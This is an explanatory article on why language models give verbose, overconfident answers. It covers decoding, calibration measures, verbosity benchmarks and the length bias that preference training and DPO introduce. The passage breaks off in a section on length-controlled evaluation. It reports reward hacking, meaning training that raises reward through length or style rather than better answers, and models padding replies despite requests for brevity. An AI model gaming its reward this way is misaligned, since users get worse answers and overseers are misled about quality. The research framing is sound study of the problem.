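# Overconfidence and verbosity in large language models, and why they resist simple fixes

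## How a language model produces an answer, and what calibration means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are often verbose and overconfident. An answer is verbose if it includes text the reader doesn't need. It is overconfident if it conveys more confidence than the model's accuracy warrants, whether through a number, the wording or simply giving an answer at all.

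Suppose someone asks two language models for the capital of Australia. The first correctly answers Canberra, but wastes the reader's time with three paragraphs that praise the question, explain what a capital city is, recount the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, repeat the answer, and give a history of the Australian parliament. The second replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney," which is false, with no sign in the wording that it might be wrong.

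The obvious fixes for verbosity and overconfidence are to make a model briefer and to make it express its doubts. These fixes may conflict, because a short answer has little room for qualifications, and a model trained to admit doubt may pad its answers with them. Whether the two faults share causes, and whether fixing one worsens the other, depends on how a model produces an answer.

### Writing one token at a time

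Models read and write in tokens, each of them a word or part of one. The list of tokens usually comes from a compression method called byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the pair that occurs most often into a new unit, and repeats until common words have a token of their own. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a mathematical account of the technology, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

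P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Decoding is the procedure that turns the probabilities into text. For example, a model might give 60% to "Canberra", 30% to "Sydney" and 10% to "Melbourne" after "The capital of Australia is". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here Canberra. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes Sydney in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. At temperature τ, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, Canberra rises to 78% and Sydney falls to 20%; as τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The rest of the sentence reads the same whichever city is chosen, so the text doesn't show how probable the city was unless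 the model goes on to write something about it.

The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new set of probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the decoder picks the end-of-sequence token or the answer reaches a maximum length. No separate step decides beforehand how long the answer should be, so small changes in the probability of the end-of-sequence token can change the length considerably. If that token has a 50% chance of being chosen at the end of each sentence, answers average two sentences, and at 20% they average five.

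No step checks whether the answer is true, either. As Baptista and colleagues point out, no hard constraint prevents a model from writing that 2 × 2 = 5; training can only make it improbable. They asked a small model, a version of Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to multiply 473 by 45. It answered 21385 instead of 21285, but gave the correct product once they added suitable guiding text to the prompt. Companies can add a search engine or a second model as a checker, but neither is part of the basic loop.

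Most frontier models are far stronger than that one but still write token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines an exception from Google DeepMind. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block, typically in 12 to 16 passes, so later words can still change earlier ones.

A language model has no separate step for length or truth, but it can hold information about both before it starts writing. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had processed a prompt but not yet written anything. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on the models' activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text). The probes could predict the length of the coming answer and, better than chance, whether a multiple-choice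 answer would be right. The models did much worse than the probes when asked directly to estimate the length of their own answers. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate predictor of answer length. At 32 billion parameters, and from the prompt alone, its estimates were off by about 10% on average for mathematics, 15% for code and 17% for general instructions.

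It is less clear how much of this amounts to planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found internal features that represent an upcoming word, such as "accountant", and cause the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it. But even the large models they studied seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets. Ordinary decoding uses only the next-token probabilities and makes no direct use of any forecast of length or correctness.

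### How training sets the probabilities

Training determines those probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the developer passes text through the model, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is small when that probability is high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

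Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the right name, but stopping in a sensible place comes largely from later training.

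The first of the later stages, instruction tuning, keeps the next-token objective but applies it to questions paired with good answers. Preference training comes next and works from comparisons. People, or other AI models, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these judgements, and the reward model then gives any answer a single score r. In the standard version, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

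P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Because each answer gets a single overall score, a point gained through style counts as much as a point gained through accuracy. If the judges have a length bias, a tendency to score an answer higher because it is longer, the reward model can learn this bias along with their better reasons for preferring an answer.

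Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the judge with a program. The program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This basic reward does not depend on how long the answer was or how sure it sounded, although some developers add a length penalty.

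OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to succeed with this method, and they brought reasoning chains into general use. A reasoning chain is text, often hidden from the user, that a model writes to work out a problem before giving its final answer. Lambert's example compares two models' responses to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model, wrote just the poem, while R1 first wrote several paragraphs of notes on bowls, fins and rhyme schemes, set off by tags. The model generates the chain with the same decoding loop as the answer, and on harder problems the chain can run to thousands of tokens.

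Developers differ in how much they rely on each stage. The published 2024 recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and only 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computation. In several 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models for different domains, then merge their skills into one final model. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten such specialists.

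### Measuring confidence against accuracy

To judge whether a model is overconfident, we need to know how confident it was in each answer and whether the answer was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adopts the definition that a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate at every level, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence may be internal, taken for instance from the output probabilities, or stated in the text, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

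Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it differs from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

Take ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, of which six are correct. Accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends this sum to answers whose confidence varies. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins each ten points wide, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

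ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

With all ten answers in one bin, the ECE is 0.30. If ten more answers are given at a stated 50% and seven are correct, their bin is underconfident by 20 points, and the ECE for the whole set is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, also uses a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident. For these twenty answers the gap is 70% − 65%, or 5 points, because the two errors largely cancel. The signed gap shows the direction of the overall error but can hide its size, while ECE measures the size of the error without showing its direction.

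ECE depends on how many bins the researcher chooses. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that it can also make an accurate model look better than it is. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of only 0.04, yet it reports that same 99% for every wrong answer. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The ten answers at 90%, six of them correct, score 0.33. Had the model reported 60% each time, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.24. Had it reported 90% for the six correct answers and 10% for the four wrong ones, its Brier score would be 0.01. The Brier score therefore rewards a model for giving its correct answers higher confidence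 than its wrong ones.

Both measures assume that each answer has one confidence score and one verdict on whether it is correct. This suits multiple-choice tests, short factual questions and mathematics. It suits the three-paragraph reply about Canberra much less well, because that reply contains a dozen separate claims, none with a numerical confidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, how to define confidence and correctness for such text is still an open problem.

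Where the measures apply, they show that different stages of training have opposite effects on calibration. Pretraining tends to leave a model fairly well calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the training penalty (in a simple two-outcome case, from 0.696 to 0.673 per question), and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. Parts of this argument remain conjecture, but the experiments fit it. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers found reliable calibration only in base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence.

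The later stages of training raise accuracy but worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six openly available models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave that option. Average accuracy rose from 68% for the base versions to 73% for the tuned versions in their normal chat format, while average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Qwen3 4B gained five points of accuracy, but its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

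The makers of the leading commercial models seldom publish comparable figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration results.

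## What counts as verbosity and how much of it there is

Verbosity is text the reader could do without. Length alone doesn't measure it, because a long answer to a hard question may contain no padding, while a two-sentence answer may be half padding. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a study of how constraints affect the helpfulness of models' answers, therefore scores coverage and concision separately. A long answer can earn full marks for concision if every sentence contributes, while a short answer that says little counts as empty, not concise.

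A long set of instructions may need headings, bullet points and bold type. This formatting adds to verbosity only when it brings in words the reader could skip, such as a heading over a single line. A hidden reasoning chain takes time and money, but it doesn't count as verbosity because the user doesn't have to read it. In published statistics, "verbosity" sometimes means something else. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a results page from a firm that tests AI models, lists under "Verbosity" the 42 million tokens that OpenAI's model wrote on nine benchmarks, against a median of 62 million for comparable models. That total matters for cost, but it doesn't measure how much of a visible answer a reader could skip.

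If someone asks for a single fact, such as the capital of Australia, nearly everything beyond that fact can be cut. But if someone asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) a healthy adult can take in a day, "up to 4 grams" answers the question and still leaves out something important. Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so a person who takes one alongside paracetamol tablets can exceed the limit without noticing. Even the shortest adequate answer should mention this. A closing line saying that the assistant is not a doctor is harder to justify, because it would fit any medical question and adds nothing about this one.

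A question with a false premise also needs a longer answer. If someone asks what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, the reply "1921" gives the right year but doesn't correct the belief that he won for relativity. The prize citation singled out his work on the photoelectric effect, so an adequate answer can't be much shorter than "1921, but for the photoelectric effect, not relativity."

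People will still disagree about many cases. A child writing a school project on the planets may want Jupiter's diameter as well as its name. Anyone measuring verbosity has to decide beforehand what the reader needs, which is easiest when almost everyone would accept an answer of a few words.

### Measuring excess length with YapBench

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, took this approach with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts. Sixty are empty or unclear, such as ":):):)", "fix this" or "thanks", and call for a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgment. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code, such as the command that counts the lines in a file. For each prompt the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. They dropped or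 rewrote prompts on which they kept disagreeing. The score for a model's answer is its excess length in characters:

YapScore = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal sufficient answer)

The YapIndex measures verbosity by counting the characters in a reply beyond the length of a minimal answer. For "Who wrote 1984?" the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984, which came out in 1949." has 49, so it scores 36. The count excludes hidden reasoning and the symbols that produce headings and bold type. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores on three types of prompt, so the types count equally even though they contain different numbers of prompts.

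They tested 76 models available by the end of 2025. These ten had the lowest excess, in characters:

| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | YapIndex (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 ± 4.8 |
| Kimi K2 (0905) | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 ± 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 ± 20.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 ± 40.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 ± 15 |
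| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 | 75.7 ± 15.3 |
| o3 | 96.5 | 47 | 109.5 | 84.3 ± 14.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 61.5 | 41 | 153.5 | 85.3 ± 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 ± 16.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 196.5 | 45.5 | 27.5 | 89.8 ± 22 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, came first by a clear margin. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered only "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all added accurate facts about Jupiter's size, and DeepSeek also covered the Great Red Spot and ended with a summary. The order below first place is less certain, and GLM-4.7's interval covers every score from second place to tenth.

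A model that is terse on one kind of prompt may be wordy on another. Grok 4 Fast typically went 1.5 characters over on code and 153.5 over on facts. GPT-5 missed the top ten overall but had the lowest excess on facts, at 8.5 characters. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation among the 57 with known release dates was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Greater ability evidently doesn't require longer answers to easy questions, and Borisov and colleagues attribute the differences largely to post-training.

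Excess length also costs money. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, so 100 extra tokens per answer would add $5 to the cost of a thousand answers.

YapBench has some limits. Borisov and colleagues did not check whether answers were correct, because they considered the prompts easy enough for almost any assistant. One question asks for the capital of Australia, and the wrong answer "Sydney" would get a perfect score of zero. The researchers also relied on their own judgment for the minimal answers, which is most debatable when the input is unclear. Someone who types only "help" might welcome a short list of things the assistant can do, but every character beyond the minimal reply counts as excess. The use of medians hides occasional very long replies. The first version includes no tasks that deserve a detailed answer and no questions with false premises,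 though the researchers plan to add both.

Comparisons with human writers cover longer answers, but they measure length rather than verbosity. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), a study of whether models can detect machine-written coursework, found that students' short answers averaged 92 characters, while models' answers to the same exercise averaged 204 to 306. For written reflections, the averages were 440 characters for students and 1,578 to 2,329 for models. Some of the extra length is substance. When asked why one piece of code was easier to read than another, a student mentioned the spacing between its parts. A model named the parts that the line breaks separated, and a teacher might prefer that longer answer.

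### Models' descriptions of their own style

A model's own report of how wordy it is is a poor guide, though asking for one is much simpler than building a benchmark. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items about typical assistant behavior, 30 times each. The answers were consistent and fell into five traits, including one labeled verbosity, which covers disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of further help. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same traits.

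Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its behavior was 0.09, close to zero. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity was only weakly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

In the same data, people's verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with word count, so people were evidently responding to more than length. The correlation was 0.87 for a panel of three AI judges, so a verbosity score from an AI judge may be little more than a word count.

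### Verbosity compensation

Some surplus text appears even when the prompt forbids it. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), in *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, studied 14 models of the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 generation, most released in 2024. They used five sets of questions with very short correct answers. Four required the model to find the answer in a supplied text, and the fifth was a modified version of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Every prompt told the model to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if it could.

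The researchers counted a response as verbose if it contained redundant tokens compared with the reference answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 samples. It classed 74% of Mistral 7B's responses as verbose, against 14% for Llama 3 70B, the lowest rate in the group. The researchers reported a frequency of 50.4% for GPT-4, which Borisov and colleagues describe as applying to some of the tasks. These figures come from an earlier generation of models and are weak evidence of how often current ones ignore a request for brevity.

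Zhang and colleagues called the behavior verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk more when they are unsure. They sorted the verbose responses that were not fully correct into five types: vagueness, repeating the question, listing several candidates, unneeded detail and unneeded formatting. One model wrote "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset, where the answer was 3,029. Another listed pig, donkey and rabbit when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear. The category covers more than removable text, since "It is very large" fails to answer the question but contains nothing to cut.

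Accuracy was measured by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. This measure favors long responses, which have more chances to include the right words. Concise responses still scored higher on average, by 58% to 44% on questions about research papers (the Qasper set), 48% to 42% on the LongBench set and 33% to 29% on questions about stories. Llama 3 70B had the largest gap on Qasper, at 53% to 29%. A few results went the other way, including Gemini 1.0 Pro's on questions about stories, where verbose answers beat concise ones by ten points.

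Part of the gap may come from the labeling method. The model that labeled responses as verbose had access to the reference answer, so it may have been more likely to apply the label to wrong responses, which contain many words that the reference lacks.

The researchers also found greater uncertainty in the longer responses on all five datasets. For open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probability to the tokens it wrote. For closed models they measured how much repeated samples differed. These results fit the idea that uncertainty produces extra words but don't prove it, because hard questions could independently make a model less certain, less accurate and wordier.

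Zhang and colleagues proposed a cascade as a remedy. A weaker model answers first, and if the detector labels its response verbose, the system discards it and sends the question to a stronger model, continuing until a response is accepted or no models remain. With a Mistral model answering first and GPT-4 as the stronger model, the share of verbose responses on Qasper fell from 63.8% to 16.2%. The cascade doesn't change the weaker model, and each rejected response adds cost. A practical version would also need a different detector, because this one compares the response with the correct answer, which a system in ordinary use doesn't have.

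### Whether length reveals errors

Some evidence suggests that longer answers are more often wrong, so a reader might treat length as a warning sign. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examined methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and found that simple length statistics often did as well as much more elaborate detectors. Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. *LSPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, cites two studies with a similar result for reasoning tasks.

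A larger comparison of more recent models found almost no difference in length between correct and incorrect responses. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models saw only the question and the options, correct responses had a median length of 280 tokens and incorrect ones 256. The effect size was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen correct response would be longer than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 52% of the time. When every model also received a report of relevant medical evidence, the medians were 660 and 668 tokens respectively, and the effect size was practically zero.

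The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues asked for a single phrase, so any additional sentence departed from the instructions. Naming an option in a multiple-choice question takes only a token or two, so most of a 250-token response must be explanation, and its length depends heavily on how much each model tends to explain. Farajiamiri and colleagues also pooled all 34 models, which could hide a pattern within any one of them. Length may still be informative to the few readers who know how much a particular model usually writes on a particular kind of question.

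Length can also affect whether readers notice a mistake. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged correct and incorrect model answers of three lengths. They had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer of medium length, compared with 25% for a short one and 31% for a long one. The estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 36–71% for medium answers and 13–42% for short ones. If the pattern holds, some explanation that looks unnecessary is worth keeping because it helps readers check the answer.

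## Why preference training and decoding make answers longer

Much of the extra length in assistants' answers comes from preference training. People choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one. Reward models learn and exaggerate this preference, and further training then produces answers much longer than the ones people compared. Decoding adds to the effect because a small drop in the probability of stopping makes answers much longer.

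### From a slight preference to a long answer

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tracked answer length through each stage of this process. They used Llama 7B, a small model from 2023, and three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a set of conversations, a model wrote both answers under prompts designed to make one of them worse, and nobody compared them.

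The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. This preference is mild and partly sensible, since a longer answer may contain more information. The reward models trained on these pairs relied on length far more heavily. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

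To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between each reward model's scores for the two answers in a pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little about which answer was better. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when the shorter one was the preferred answer. A small reward model can easily detect length but may not have the knowledge to judge whether an answer is correct or helpful.

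Reinforcement learning then amplifies the bias. Suppose a reward model learned nothing from WebGPT except which of two answers is longer. To reproduce a 55.7% preference, it would give the longer answer a lead of ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. Training that maximizes the score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, has a known optimum:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

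Here β is the strength of the drift penalty, which Singhal and colleagues set at 0.04. At that setting, a lead of 0.23 points multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and real reward models respond to more than length, but the calculation shows how a choice people make 56% of the time can become one a model makes almost every time.

In the experiment, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvements other than length should raise scores within a band. Gains within bands made up only 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a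 shift toward longer answers.

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training. In a run with a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began, so they could not get much longer.

### Rewarding length alone

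Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignored what an answer said:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, so 50% means no improvement:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
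|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Reward for length alone, no drift penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may have a length bias, but a preference for long answers can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

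The researchers suspect that the drift penalty made the difference. The easiest ways to add length, such as repetition, would take a model far from its starting point, so the penalty may push it toward adding description instead. Some of the extra text may therefore have been useful. The result still reflects poorly on the learned reward models, which were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons but did no better on average than a formula that measured only length.

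The researchers tried, with mixed results, to stop answers from getting longer. They strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, penalized length directly, rescaled rewards, and left long answers out of training. Answers were still longer than the starting model's in every run where training succeeded, and the length penalty made training fail on both WebGPT and Stack.

Changing the preference data worked better on Stack, where the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting model averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the judges preferred it to the standard version 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance. On RLCD, balancing barely weakened the link between length and score.

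The problem extends beyond these three settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys ways that training raises a reward without improving the answers. It describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common of these. It also reports a length bias in reward models that grade each step of a reasoning chain.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, the language model itself trains on the pairs of answers, and its own probabilities serve as the reward:

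implicit reward = β × log(probability under the model / probability under the reference)

DPO widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. These rewards are measured relative to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. DPO can have the same bias as a reward model, even though it doesn't train a separate one.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the size of the implicit reward therefore depends on the answer's length. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made every token 2% more probable than under the reference model. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of about 0.2 and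 a 300-token answer has one of about 0.6, even though every token's probability rose by the same proportion. By this argument, DPO overrates preferred answers that are long and underrates those that are short.

The algebra alone doesn't settle the matter, because DPO also gives a pair less weight once the gap between its two rewards is large, and pairs with a long preferred answer may reach that point sooner. Experiments by Lu and colleagues are more persuasive. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The preferred answer was always the longer one in the first subset and always the shorter one in the second. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that began with an average score of 49.7% on five benchmarks. DPO on the longer-preferred pairs raised the average to 51.0%. DPO on the shorter-preferred pairs lowered it to 40.6% and reduced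 the score on a test of following instructions from 37% to 6%.

The researchers then changed the calculation to draw the same number of tokens from both answers in a pair, a method they call SamPO. Training on the shorter-preferred pairs with SamPO left the average at 49.7%. Both runs used the same pairs, so the pairs' content can't explain the collapse.

On the full dataset, DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers from 262 to 372 tokens, an increase of 42%. Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers barely changed, averaging 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after. Lu and colleagues think this is likely because Meta had already put that model through extensive preference training.

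DPO can also lengthen answers when the data contain hardly any length bias. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used conversations collected by Anthropic and summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the conversations (5% longer), and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries (8% longer). After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

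Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward, which had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets. However, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained model wrote. The bias thus appeared mainly on answers unlike those in the training data, so a developer who checked only the original pairs would have missed it.

Their remedy adds a per-token length penalty to DPO, which gives more weight to pairs where the shorter answer won. Compared with ordinary DPO at the same average answer length, it improved win rates by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries, as judged by GPT-4. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another modification shortened answers by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

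Corrections for length can also make answers too short. SimPO replaces the sum over tokens with an average. When Lu and colleagues used it to train a small model on Anthropic's conversations, answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 under DPO. In one case, the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links", but the SimPO model replied only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so automatic judges don't always reward length.

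### The probability of stopping

Whatever the training method, it can lengthen answers only by changing the probabilities used in decoding. The probability of the end-of-sequence token matters most. Suppose the chance of stopping after each sentence is a constant h. An answer has exactly n sentences if the model continues n − 1 times and then stops:

P(n sentences) = (1 − h)^(n−1) × h

The average answer length is 1/h sentences, where h is the chance of stopping after each sentence. Halving h from 20% to 10% therefore doubles the average from five sentences to ten. Lengths also vary widely, and when h is 10%, about one answer in eight is longer than 20 sentences.

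A small adjustment is enough to halve h. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. Lowering the end token's logit by 0.81 takes h from 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. A real model's chance of stopping varies, from tiny in the middle of a list to much higher once it has covered the question. But a modest drop in that chance at each natural stopping point still makes the answer much longer.

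*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) shows how directly the end token controls length in models that describe images. The study added a constant to the end token's logit at every step. With greedy decoding, a higher constant makes the model stop earlier but leaves the text before that point unchanged. This makes length easy to adjust, but each shorter caption is only the opening of the longer one, not a summary of it.

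Preference training can shift the probability of the end token. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for therapeutic conversations with autistic children. They found that ordinary DPO caused such a shift, which occurred alongside repetition and some very long outputs.

Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes earlier work in which image-describing models trained on long captions kept writing after they had covered everything relevant. Some translation models instead stop too early.

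Answers can also run too long after distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's probabilities, if the two models use different tokens to stop. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) examines cases where the student mostly stops with a general end-of-text token and the teacher with an end-of-turn token. The student can then become less likely to stop, because the teacher gives little probability to the student's usual token. Treating the two tokens as equivalent during training restored reliable stopping.

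A repetition loop is the extreme case. In ordinary text, a phrase that has occurred several times in a row is likely to occur again, and models learn this pattern, so each repeat can make the next one more probable. Under greedy decoding, the end token may never become the most probable choice, in which case the model repeats the same sentence until it reaches the maximum length. Sampling can end the loop because each step has some chance of producing a different token, but if the chance of leaving the loop is 1% per repeat, it lasts 100 repeats on average.

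A hard token limit ends a loop, but it doesn't make an ordinary answer concise, because the decoder cuts the text off at the limit without changing what came before. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the model writes three paragraphs of background before giving the dose and the warning about cold remedies. A limit that falls after the third paragraph would leave only the background. The model has to be trained or prompted to write concisely from the start.

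### Comparing models at equal length

If an automatic judge favors long answers, developers can mistake a wordier model for a better one. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, gives a model 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare the model's answers with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a prompt could change this win rate. They told the baseline model either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. Against its own standard answers, the model won 22.9% of comparisons with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

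Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length. It uses a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), from three parts:

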